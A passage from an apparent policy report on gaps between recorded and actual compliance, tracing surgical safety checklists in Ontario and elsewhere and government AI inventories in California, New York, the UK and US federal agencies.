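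Other supporters of the checklist also distrusted the figures. In Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, Bryce Taylor and three co-authors called Ontario's compliance data suspect because nobody audited them. Taylor had been surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution and recalled surgeons there who needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously. He and one co-author had led Toronto's part in the WHO study, so they had some stake in the outcome.

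They also argued that the small fall in deaths was real. With a P value of 0.07, they wrote, one could be 93% confident that 70 people had died because hospitals were not using the checklist. But a P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real change, so it doesn't justify that confidence. It also can't separate the effect of the checklist from anything else that improved surgery in those months.

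Urbach and colleagues had conceded in the original study that poor adherence might explain their result. But in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues observed that few critics had considered the simpler possibility that the checklist did not work very well. Hospital accreditation bodies had long required staff to mark the surgical site and verify the patient's identity, so the checklist may have added little. Earlier research had also suggested that even perfect care could not halve the death rate.

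They had a further reason to doubt the early studies. Staff tend to skip the checklist for the patients in most danger, such as emergency cases, so a study that compares earlier patients only with later ones who had a completed checklist will leave out many of the later patients who died. Urbach and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no randomised trial had yet shown the checklist to be effective, and called for trials that randomise whole hospitals. Their own study was also an uncontrolled before-and-after comparison, but it included all patients, whether or not staff had completed a checklist.

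Some of the objections concern the study more than the checklist. Atul Gawande, who helped lead the original WHO work, suggested that the study might have included too few operations, and operations that were not complex enough, according to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*. There were enough operations to detect an effect as large as earlier studies had found, but perhaps not a smaller one. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, a checklist may also fail to help when complications are already rare. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was 0.71%, already lower than the 0.8% that the WHO hospitals reached with it.

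### Why the death rate fits either kind of decoupling

Leape's explanation is policy–practice decoupling, in which staff ticked the boxes without doing the checklist. Urbach and colleagues defend an explanation closer to means–ends decoupling, in which staff may have done the checklist but it saved few lives. The death rate can't show which explanation is right, because it would change little under either one.

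Let a be the share of operations in which the team really goes through the checklist, and e the proportion by which doing so reduces deaths. If e is the same for every operation and nothing else changes, deaths fall by the proportion ae. In Ontario they fell by about 8.5%. If e is 43%, as the early studies suggested, teams would have really used the checklist in about 20% of operations. If a is 98%, as the hospitals reported, using the checklist would reduce deaths by about 9%. Many pairs of values between these two fit the Ontario result equally well.

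The same difficulty arose with the violation rate and the candour rate, because only their product affected the chance of a unanimous report. Statistical uncertainty makes it worse here, since even with e fixed at 43%, real use could be anywhere from none to nearly half of operations within the confidence interval.

AI overseers will often be in a weaker position than Ontario, which had a count of deaths. An agency that assesses the risks of a benefits system may have no count of wrongly refused claims, leaving the overseer with only the record that the assessment took place.

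### What observers saw in the operating theatre

Estimating a requires watching the practice itself. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports observations at ten hospitals and describes earlier comparisons of records with observation. One of these, *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012), covers a children's hospital.

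| Setting | What hospitals or their records reported | What observers saw |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 854 observations | Over 90% of hospitals answering a survey had introduced the checklist | Staff confirmed the patient and procedure in 95–99% of operations, but discussed expected blood loss in 19% |
| Five UK hospitals, 294 operations | Staff used a checklist in 95% of operations | Staff communicated all the information in 55% |
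| Children's hospital | Staff completed the pre-incision section in 100% of operations | Staff did not address most items as designed, or did not address them at all |

The children's hospital gives the clearest case of paper compliance, because the record and the observation concern the same section of the same checklist. Levy and colleagues blamed poor implementation and dissemination. The comparison in Colorado is looser because the survey asked whether a hospital had introduced the checklist, while observers recorded individual items in individual operations. A hospital could therefore have answered honestly and still followed the checklist poorly during operations.

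The Colorado observers were mostly theatre staff with no part in the operation, and they watched without the team's knowledge, which should have made people less likely to change their behaviour. Before the incision, team members introduced themselves in only 30% of operations, reviewed the anaesthetist's concerns in 39% and displayed essential images in 36%. Three hospitals completed the pre-anaesthetic section at most 5% of the time, while two reviewed at least some of its items more than 90% of the time. The 1970s theory predicts such wide variation under nearly universal adoption.

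Some of the omissions may have been reasonable. Anaesthetists often see patients just before they enter the operating theatre, so a check that observers missed could have happened then. People who work together every day don't need introductions, and a surgeon may see little point in discussing blood loss before a routine hernia repair. Biffl and colleagues did not record enough about each operation to test this.

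The high figures also need careful interpretation. Staff in Colorado were most reliable at confirming the patient, the procedure and the site, the sort of checks that accreditation bodies in North America already required. A good part of the compliance that observers saw may therefore predate the checklist. Teams most often skipped the items that involved talking to one another, which Leape considers the main purpose of the exercise. In AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he describes the real aim as making everyone in the room feel personally responsible for safety.

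A hospital can complete one section of a checklist almost perfectly and neglect another. Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, observed teams at the University Hospital of Basel in Switzerland, which had introduced a version of the checklist in 2014. In 72 checks before the first incision, teams completed nearly every item 96% to 100% of the time. In 32 checks at the end of an operation, they carried out the procedure correctly only seven times (22%). Usually a surgeon or nurse had already left, or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere.

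The team openly acknowledged the observers in about a fifth of the Basel observations, so their presence may have raised the first figure, but the second was still low. The final check failed because it came when the people it needed had other work. A hospital that reported only one overall rate would hide this failure.

### How a false tick happens

Observation shows that records overstate practice but seldom shows why. Gagliardi, Straus, Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 29 nurses, 13 surgeons and 9 anaesthetists across Canada in 2011. Most interviewees said teams reviewed the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said staff marked it complete when it was not.

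An Ontario surgeon explained that a nurse who left the form incomplete could expect a manager to ask why the operation had gone ahead. In the incentive model's terms, the nurse faces an awkward conversation for honestly leaving a box blank, but no consequence for falsely ticking it unless somebody was watching. The nurse also has little power to make the team carry out the checklist, so the person who certified compliance often did not control it. Several people described surgeons who refused to take part and nurses who felt too intimidated to press them.

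Other inaccurate ticks came from loose definitions. A surgeon in British Columbia said staff counted the checklist as complete if they had done some part of it. Many people did not know who should lead the review, had learned about the checklist from an email or memo, and had received little training. These inaccuracies look like the emergent gaps that Crilly and colleagues describe, since nobody seems to have set out to deceive the ministry.

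The interviews also weaken Leape's argument from the unmodified forms. Most participants said their hospitals had changed the checklist considerably, often to fit existing routines, and Gagliardi and colleagues concluded that these changes had removed some of the team discussion the checklist was meant to produce. Staff can complete an adapted checklist without doing what it records, just as they can a standard one, so the wording of the form is poor evidence of whether they follow it.

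Interviews can't measure how often people tick boxes falsely. Only 22 of the 607 doctors the researchers invited took part, and they may have had stronger views than the rest. Still, 17 of the 51 participants worked in Ontario, and they spoke in months when the province's hospitals were reporting at least 98% compliance.

An official definition of compliance can also be loose. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, analysed 8,622 operations at twelve hospitals that recorded their own use of the checklist. The project counted a section as applied if staff had completed at least one item, which gave an average of 91%. Counting only the sections that hospitals classed as fully applied gave 81%. Hospitals also wrote their own checklists, ranging from 18 to 50 items, so some had a much easier standard to meet. Fridrich and colleagues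 warn that a high rate can create a false sense of safety.

### How much the observations settle

These observations make Leape's explanation for Ontario more plausible, although most come from elsewhere. If records overstated practice in a children's hospital and five UK hospitals, and staff in Canada describe the same habit, a true compliance rate of 98% in Ontario is hard to believe. The true rate could still have been well above the 20% that would reconcile Ontario's death rate with the early studies.

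The observations don't rule out means–ends decoupling either, because a low value of a leaves e unknown. Urbach and colleagues discuss a Dutch study that bears on e. After the Netherlands made the checklist mandatory, staff at one hospital fully completed it for 39% of operations. Compared with before, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a completed checklist, 16% higher for those with a partly completed one and 57% higher for those with none. These figures overstate the evidence for the checklist, because teams complete it more often when an operation is planned and the patient is fairly healthy, and such patients were less likely to die in any case.

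Even direct observation of a checklist may miss how well staff carry it out. Periop Leader, a trade publication, summarises a study of 591 operations in which staff addressed about 96% of the checklist items before the incision, whether or not a delay occurred during surgery. The researchers also scored how purposefully staff completed the items, and operations with a delay averaged 77.1%, compared with 80.5% for those without. The difference is small, and hurried teams might both rush the checklist and forget equipment, which could cause delays. But an observer who recorded only whether someone read each item aloud would have seen no difference between the two groups.

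### When practice caught up with the form

Decoupling need not be permanent. ECRI (2014) describes a children's hospital where staff properly carried out the checklist in 30% of operations at first and 96% two years later. Everyone had initially expected surgeons to lead it, but nobody had specified what they should do. The hospital involved staff in adapting the checklist, clarified its definitions and standardised how teams should carry it out. Rogers, Kao and colleagues (2014) reported the work in *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist*. Levy, one of the researchers who had earlier documented a gap between records and practice, was a co-author.

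Gagliardi and colleagues cite a similar success. In one study, teams completed every item 54% of the time when surgeons led the whole checklist. After each team member took charge of the part closest to their own role, the figure rose to 97% and stayed there for 18 months. The change made each item the responsibility of someone who could perform it. Longer experience with the checklist seems to have helped less. In the Canadian interviews, people who had used it for more than a year described much the same problems as those who had used it for less.

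Taylor and co-authors offer Scotland as the contrast to Ontario. The Scottish health service appointed local champions at every hospital and monitored how staff put the checklist into use. Surgical death rates had been flat for three years beforehand, then fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points a year in the three years after full implementation. The fall was sustained, but each year's drop was about the size of the one Urbach and colleagues found in Ontario, and Scotland had no comparison group either. Two of the Scottish study's four authors worked for the Scottish government. Scotland's better monitoring is a good reason to trust its reports of use more than Ontario's, but a weaker reason to credit the checklist with the fall in deaths.

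A project in Michigan's intensive care units went further in measuring results. Its checklist covered inserting central lines, which are tubes into large veins that can cause bloodstream infections. According to The Incidental Economist, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of line use within 18 months. The checklist was part of a larger programme that also gave staff training and a cart with the right supplies and, except in emergencies, let a colleague stop a doctor who broke the procedure. Leape adds that each hospital's chief executive had to sign a commitment, and that teams spent five months preparing.

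Michigan's teams also received regular reports of their infection rates. A unit that ticked every box while its patients kept getting infections would have seen the discrepancy within months. Ontario's public figure for checklist use gave hospitals no comparable signal. The Michigan result also comes from a before-and-after comparison, and so much changed at once that nobody can say how much the checklist contributed. But infections would probably not have fallen that far if staff had only been filling in forms.

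Efforts to make organizations follow a policy in practice can make the policy less effective at achieving its purpose. Overseers find it easiest to enforce rules that are concrete, uniform and backed by strong incentives, but such rules leave little room to adapt to unforeseen cases. For example, a regulator could require every agency to run the same error test on its AI systems and watch to confirm that every test took place. If the test can't detect a system's main errors, even full compliance would do little to protect anyone.

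## AI inventories that leave systems out

When an agency leaves an AI system out of an inventory, there is no record of that system to check, and any later figure on testing or safeguards omits it too. By contrast, a hospital that falsely ticks a checklist has at least counted the operation. California is the best-documented case of such omissions, because largely the same agencies answered the same legal question two years in a row and gave very different answers.

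### The definition and its exits

Assembly Bill 302, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2023, requires the California Department of Technology to compile a yearly inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or buy, or have proposed to use, develop or buy. An *automated decision system* is a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. It must issue a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, that assists or replaces a human's discretionary decision and materially affects people. The system is *high-risk* if those decisions have a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions on access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The law excludes databases, calculators, spam filters and a few other tools.

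An agency can therefore leave a system out by deciding that it fails any one of these conditions. Software that shows a caseworker a table of past payments may have no simplified output. If a regulation fixes the consequence of a score, there is arguably no discretionary decision for the score to assist.

"Assist" is the broadest word in the definition, since almost any information helps somebody decide something. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a system that recommends whether to approve or deny benefits. Agencies should report such a system even though state employees make the final decision. But staff rely on the output in all three of the department's examples, so it is unclear whether agencies should also report a system whose score staff only glance at among other papers. The department tells agencies that need help interpreting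 the law to contact their own legal counsel, so two agencies with the same software could get different advice.

### Zero in the first year

For the 2024 inventory, the California Department of Technology emailed instructions to information officers at 204 agencies, printed the definition on the form, and sent weekly reminders. The 198 agencies that replied, including all 140 executive departments, declared no systems. Among them were the corrections, employment and cannabis departments, which each declared a system the following year.

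The department had no way to know whether this was right. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that even when an agency had a contract for a system, his department didn't know whether or how the agency used it.

Outsiders knew of some systems that might have qualified as high-risk. Over the 2020 holidays, California's Employment Development Department paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after software from Thomson Reuters scored claims for fraud. A state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The department declared no high-risk systems in 2024 and refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the software, saying disclosure could help criminals.

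CalMatters also found three analyses by legislative staff of a bill that would have made agencies assess the risks of algorithms behind "consequential decisions". The staff put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with ongoing costs in the billions. Those figures are hard to explain if the state has no such algorithms. Porat suggested that agencies might have been thinking of future systems. That is possible, and an estimate based on the bill's own definition is a poor substitute for a count of systems, but the mismatch was a good reason to ask more questions.

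In January 2026, the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization repeated the count of zero high-risk systems to legislators in *Department of Technology* (2026), its analysis of a bill to extend the inventory from 2029 to 2032. The bill's author justified continued oversight by the "imminent adoption" of high-risk systems across state government, although some agencies had been using them for years. The extension was not enacted in that bill, which instead became a law about remote access to connected vehicles, according to CalMatters' *SB 719* (2026).

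### Eight systems in the second year

The next inventory, for 2025, was due by January 1, 2026, but the department released it in June. It had surveyed 182 agencies, fewer than in the first survey, mostly because California State University now had one entry instead of 24. All 175 agencies that had to answer did so. The department excused the other seven, four because another agency's answer covered them and three because they were inactive, exempt or not state agencies.

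Four agencies declared eight systems.

| System | Agency | What it produces | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Scores for an inmate's needs, such as treatment for substance abuse, and a suggested rehabilitation plan | In use |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | A score from 1 to 5 for the risk of a felony arrest within three years of release | In use |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommended sanctions for parole violations, and advice on whether to discharge a parolee | In use |
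| Proctorio | State University | Ratings of students' behaviour in online exams | In use |
| Turnitin AI detection | State University | The likelihood that AI wrote a student's work | In use |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development | A high, medium or low fraud risk for each unemployment claim | In use |
| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Cannabis Control | A view on whether packaging might appeal to children | In development |
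| Customised language model | State University | A list of job applicants who meet the minimum qualifications | Discontinued in October 2025 |

Some of the omitted systems were old. The corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS, and state regulations require it to use both COMPAS and the Static Risk Assessment. The department probably knew about a tool that its own rules prescribe. More likely, somebody decided that COMPAS was out of scope or filled in the form without much thought.

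These tools also have significant effects. Inmates who score 5 on the Static Risk Assessment can't join the state's community re-entry programmes, and parole staff must supervise them as "High Control". The corrections department cannot change an automated score. An inmate who disputes one has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

### What the interviews could find

The department first checked whether each 2025 declaration was complete. It then wrote follow-up questions based on the statute, such as whether anyone had switched on the relevant features and whether the system materially affected any natural person. It met with the agencies to review their answers. An agency could then either confirm its system, which went into the inventory, or amend its answer with the department's guidance.

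Ten agencies declared fifteen systems, and six of them withdrew seven. Most of the withdrawals look sensible. The state's stem-cell research institute had declared a cybersecurity tool. The California Science Center had declared a camera system whose automated features it had disabled. The health care access department had declared a funding portal that used no machine learning or data analytics. The transport department said its two systems informed broad research on traffic and made no decisions about individuals.

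Two cases are harder to judge from outside. The Department of Finance withdrew an AI system for analysing bills because it did not materially affect any natural person, which is true only if indirect effects are not counted. The Department of Rehabilitation withdrew "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" because it used only compilations of data, which the statute excludes. That may be right, although the word "Modeling" suggests it did more.

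All seven explanations give the same two reasons in much the same words: no natural person was materially affected, and there was no simplified output to assist a decision. Five mention consulting the technology department, which agreed with every withdrawal. The similarity could be harmless, since people who apply the same definition with the same adviser will naturally write alike, but the seven statements shouldn't count as seven separate legal opinions.

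One of the department's questions also doesn't fit the statute well. The department asked whether a system produced a simplified output for immediate decisions or a more complex output that fed into a comprehensive review before anyone acted. A score that feeds into a longer review still assists the decision, but an agency could easily infer from the question that such a score doesn't count. The department did keep COMPAS and the fraud software, though, and both feed into human review.

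The procedure was much weaker at finding omissions. An interview about one system might reveal another at the same agency, but 165 agencies declared nothing at any stage. The department's account of its method mentions no interviews with them. The option to declare late was little help to an agency that wrongly believed it had nothing to declare. Interviewing even a small random sample of the 165 would have tested their answers directly.

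According to KPBS, the department attributed the higher count to a more thorough evaluation of agencies' responses, including meetings to question them about their systems. The meetings can't fully explain the increase, because they took place only after an agency had declared something. In 2024, the same procedure would have led to no meetings and the same count of zero. The difference was that ten agencies came forward, possibly because they had clearer instructions, had read press coverage of the first report, or expected that someone would now look at their answers. The published evidence doesn't show which of these reasons applied.

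In 2025, six of 175 agencies, or 3.4%, declared only systems they later decided were out of scope. If agencies had made such mistakes independently and at the same rate in 2024, the first year, the chance that none of the 198 would do so is about one in a thousand. Conditions differed between the two years, and some agencies might have corrected an early mistake before publication. But the calculation suggests that something in the first survey pushed agencies towards answering "none", whether or not they had a system to declare.

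### Did the agencies apply a narrow law correctly?

A lawyer could defend the original count of zero high-risk systems. The corrections department uses COMPAS to help place inmates in rehabilitation programmes, not to set their release dates. Its staff are taught never to rely on the score alone, and they can override it. The fraud software prompts officials to ask a claimant for more information, and a human reviews all its output. Unemployment benefits are also not among the six areas the statute names. On this view, the law covers only a small class of systems, the agencies found that theirs fell outside it, and journalists were using "high-risk" in its everyday sense.

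The second inventory undermines most of this defence. Both reports quote the same definition, and in 2025 the same agencies decided that it covered these tools, even with overrides and human review. The employment department entered "unemployment insurance" as a separate area, and the cannabis department declared a tool for checking packaging, so both treated the six named areas as examples, which fits the word "including" in the statute. Agencies either under-declared in 2024 or over-declared in 2025, but the department confirmed the eight systems only after questioning the agencies about them, which makes over-declaration less likely. The 2024 readings may have been sincere, but they were probably wrong for at least some of the systems.

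The defence is stronger for other systems that critics have named. Siegel Singh (2026), in *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons*, said the zero was easy to dispute with a web search and listed seven publicly known uses of automation in California government. Only one of them, the unemployment fraud software, appears in the 2025 inventory. Among the other bodies on the list, the finance and transport departments declared systems and then withdrew them, three answered the survey and declared nothing, and the Student Aid Commission isn't required to answer.

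But the list also includes a chatbot for students and a framework for matching health records, neither of which obviously produces a score or recommendation about a person. The most troubling entry is Covered California, the state's health insurance exchange, which uses automated document processing to help determine who is eligible for affordable insurance. Access to health care is one of the areas the law names. The software may be outside the law's scope if it only reads pay slips into a database, but it is probably within it if it shows staff that an applicant qualifies. The technology department's lists show that the exchange answered both surveys, although CalMatters described it as exempt from reporting.

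General-purpose assistants are a growing problem for AI inventories. KPBS noted that the 2025 report omits Poppy, an assistant for state employees that 67 departments gave input on during its pilot phase, and the State University's contract with OpenAI for a version of ChatGPT. Whether either tool counts as a high-risk system depends on how it is used. Summarising a meeting raises no question under the law, but an employee who asks the tool to rank job applicants has probably turned it into a high-risk system, and the information officer who fills in the survey may never hear of it.

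### New York City: every agency complies, and the list is incomplete

New York City's Local Law 35 requires agencies to report each year the machine-learning and predictive tools they use in decisions that affect the public, including tools that only inform an official's choice. Nineteen agencies reported 86 tools for 2025, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026).

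At a City Council hearing in October 2024, an official of the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which collects the reports, told council members: "We've had a 100% compliance for all 4 years" (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology*, 2024). But agencies certify their own compliance, and the office has no mechanism to verify all their submissions independently, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). The office does offer guidance, and it told the council it would follow up on concerns about particular tools. The 100% figure therefore measures whether agencies filed and certified their reports, and can't establish that they listed every tool.

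Most agencies seem to have nothing to list. *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (citymeetings.nyc, 2024) records that the office was coordinating with 45 agencies and had recently added 24 more offices, including the council's own. If the same 69 bodies were still in the process for 2025, about 50 had no tools in the published report. Some of these are probably small offices that use none.

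At the same hearing, Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez raised a change that makes those blanks harder to interpret. Reports before 2023 gave both the number of tools agencies identified and the number they reported. Later reports give only the second number. Alex Foard of the technology office explained that the older format belonged to a 2019 executive order, which Local Law 35 had since replaced. The reason sounds innocent, but the gap between the two numbers had given readers a rough idea of how many tools agencies found and then left out of the report.

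State auditors have twice found weaknesses. The first audit, by State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, covered 2019 to 2022 and concluded that the city lacked an effective framework for governing AI, as City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reported. In one of its examples, Department of Buildings officials said that they had no AI policies because the department did not use AI. Yet the department allowed inspectors in its façade safety programme to use AI tools to look for defects, alongside any hands-on inspection, and did not require them to disclose this, according to Forum. The officials' answer could be sincere if they took "use" to mean software that the department itself runs, although who runs the software makes little difference to the safety of people walking under a façade.

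DiNapoli's office followed up on August 27, 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city had only partially implemented each of the three earlier recommendations, agencies were not clearly reporting their use of AI tools, and the city still had no consensus on what AI means. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), DiNapoli said the city lacked a complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use, and auditors noted that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. The technology office replied that its latest Local Law 35 report contained a record number of tools.

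The two sides are partly talking about different lists. Local Law 35 covers tools that affect the public, but DiNapoli wants an inventory of AI tools across agencies. An agency can therefore comply fully with the law and still leave out an internal drafting assistant. Counting the records doesn't answer the criticism, because the count doesn't show how many tools are still missing.

The city was due to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. That summer, City Hall said the budget included six positions for the office, but had announced little else about it. Complaints would at least provide evidence from people outside the agencies.

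### The United Kingdom: a register with few entries

Readers can infer little from an agency's absence from an AI inventory when agencies with nothing to list don't have to say so, as in Britain. The government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and announced in February 2024 that it would be mandatory for central departments. The standard calls for a public record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee.

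In a National Audit Office survey from autumn 2023, 37% of the 87 government bodies that responded said they had already deployed AI. Some of that AI would have been internal, and some of the bodies may have been outside the mandatory scope, so the gap between the survey figure and the number of records is not a count of missing records. Still, the low number of records suggests late or incomplete reporting. California's 175 answers at least show who claimed to have no relevant systems, whereas a British department with no entry might have no relevant tools, be exempt, or not have done the paperwork yet.

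### New York State: one product, two answers

New York State's AI inventory has entries from only 13 of roughly 100 agencies. A 2024 state policy requires agencies to report AI that directly affects the public by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. The 13 agencies listed 19 programs, from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people. The Office of Information Technology Services, which compiles the list, attached a warning that it had not independently validated the entries. Its director, Dru Rai, guessed at a budget hearing that the list was "smaller than it should be".

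New York Focus compared the inventory with contracts and other public records. Both the State Police and the state's homeland security division use Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats, but only the homeland security division listed it. The technology is the same, so it can't explain the difference in reporting, but the two agencies may use it differently. The State Police said it used Dataminr only for notifications and never for criminal investigations. An agency that reads "directly impacts the public" narrowly could decide that such a use doesn't need to be listed. Alternatively, the State Police might have declared Dataminr and asked the state to withhold the entry for safety reasons, which the policy allows. The state has not disclosed how many entries it withheld, so readers can't tell from the public list alone whether a missing system was withheld or never declared.

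The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools, for verifying documents and translating forms, but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. An agency that reports some tools can still leave out a more sensitive one, and an overseer who checked only the agencies that reported none would have missed this omission.

The inventory also leaves out some systems used by local governments. At least seven county social services departments use AI chatbots to handle calls about benefits, and none of the chatbots is listed. Onondaga County said that it had not taken part in the first round but would join the next. The state's criminal justice agency, which funds licence plate readers and other police technology through grants to local governments, has no entry either. The technology office itself decided that the agency used no product meeting the state's definition of AI.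 The agency does not track what AI its grant recipients use.

In an April 2025 audit, the state comptroller found that agencies had inadequate guidance and no training in how to identify AI, and warned that the inventory would miss some uses. The technology office has since provided more documentation and training. But a policy update in June 2026 narrowed the reporting duty from "state entities" to "state agencies", without clarifying whether bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority must report. The second inventory is due online on December 30, 2026.

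## How US federal agencies reported meeting AI deadlines

US federal agencies have had to list their AI systems since the end of 2020, three years before California passed its law. A second requirement, which took effect in April 2026, is that agencies have safeguards for their riskiest systems or stop using them. That deadline offers a rare chance to see what agencies do when a system they have already listed doesn't meet the requirement.

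### The first inventories

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in the last weeks of his first term. It required agencies to prepare inventories of their AI *use cases*, the specific purposes for which they use AI, but excluded research and classified work. Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022.

That year Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho looked for public evidence that agencies had done what this order, an earlier order and a 2020 law required. In Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022), they report that they could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements. Roughly half or more of the agencies had filed no inventory, and 88% of those examined had not produced a required plan identifying their powers to regulate AI. Agencies may have met some of the other requirements without publishing anything, so the true rate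 could be higher, but this can't explain the missing inventories, which agencies were supposed to publish.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, then examined the inventories that existed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty reported a total of 1,241 current and planned uses of AI, of which 888 were public. Only five supplied complete information on every use. Agencies omitted the stage of development for 346 uses, and Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage. Nine agencies listed a total of 277 research projects that the instructions excluded, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

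These are mostly faults in the entries agencies made. The auditors compared each inventory with the official instructions, which can reveal blank fields and duplicates but is unlikely to reveal a system that nobody listed. Three agencies said they had no AI uses: the housing department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration. Evidence about the Small Business Administration came out in 2026.

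In status notes from 2024, GAO reported that at least eight departments still had not finished the inventory fixes it had recommended. Homeland Security had offered its next inventory as proof of improvement, but GAO found that gaps remained.

### The order whose tasks were all done on time

In 2024, the White House announced that federal agencies had completed on time every task due by then under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* presents a tracker that divides the order into 150 requirements, but outsiders can confirm that a requirement was met only if somebody has published evidence. For example, anyone can confirm that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued the first government-wide AI policy in March 2024. But if a task was to send the president a report or set up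 an internal group, outsiders may have only the White House's word that it was done.

The announcement counted tasks, including writing the policy, but did not measure whether agencies followed the policy or used AI safely. The policy required safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety, and the first release of the 2024 inventory had 227 such uses, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, by BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits, reports that OMB gave agencies an extra year to put the safeguards in place for 206 uses. Agencies had told OMB that they struggled to arrange independent evaluations and finish impact assessments.

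The 227 and the 206 may not cover exactly the same systems, but they suggest that most of the riskiest uses lacked at least one safeguard within months of the White House's announcement. The announcement could still be entirely true. In Raustiala's terms, agencies had implemented the order, but many of their systems did not yet comply with the policy that came out of it.

GAO noted in May 2024 that OMB had still not given agencies the template for their AI plans that the 2020 law required. That task wasn't on the White House's list, so missing it didn't affect the perfect score.

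According to GAO, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and OMB then issued new policies on how agencies use and buy AI.

### Comply or stop by 3 April 2026

OMB director Russell Vought set out the new rules on AI use in a memorandum called *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum defines AI as *high-impact* when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, and access to jobs, housing or government services.

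A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. But under a footnote, AI can be part of such a decision without being high-impact, as long as its output is not a principal basis for the decision. The Biden-era test was broader because it also covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome.

The memorandum lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies should presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks a use on the list doesn't meet the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and OMB sees the explanation only if it asks.

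For every high-impact use, an agency must adopt seven minimum practices:

- test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions
- complete an impact assessment, which a reviewer outside the development team examines and a named official signs to accept the risk
- monitor the AI for harm and declining performance
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
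- offer people a timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback.

The reviewer works for the same agency, so the review is not an independent check on what the agency says about itself.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. The memorandum exempts small, short pilots that the chief AI officer has certified. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular use if following it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

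OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) turns the practices into nine inventory fields, which agencies fill in only for fully deployed high-impact uses. Most are multiple-choice questions, such as whether the agency has tested the AI and whether an appeal process exists. None requires agencies to report test results, so an agency could truthfully answer "yes" to the testing question even if the AI had failed the test.

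The guidance is stricter about omissions. Agencies must include an AI use when in doubt, and may not withhold one to hide a breach of the law or avoid embarrassment. An agency that uses no AI must post a notice saying so. Outside the exempt defence and intelligence bodies, any agency that publishes neither an inventory nor a notice has therefore broken the reporting rule, whether or not it uses AI.

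### What the 2025 inventory contains

OMB's combined file for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies labelled 445 (12%) high-impact. They labelled another 110 "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact". AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tabulates the file, lists 215 high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs, 114 at Justice, 55 at Homeland Security and 29 at Energy. It lists only two among the health department's 447 uses and one among NASA's 425.

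The reported growth in federal AI use depends on which 2024 total is used. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts growth since 2024 at 105%, starting from 1,757 uses. The technology news site FedScoop puts it at nearly 70% in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, starting from 2,133. The first release of the 2024 inventory lacked several agencies, including the transport and education departments.

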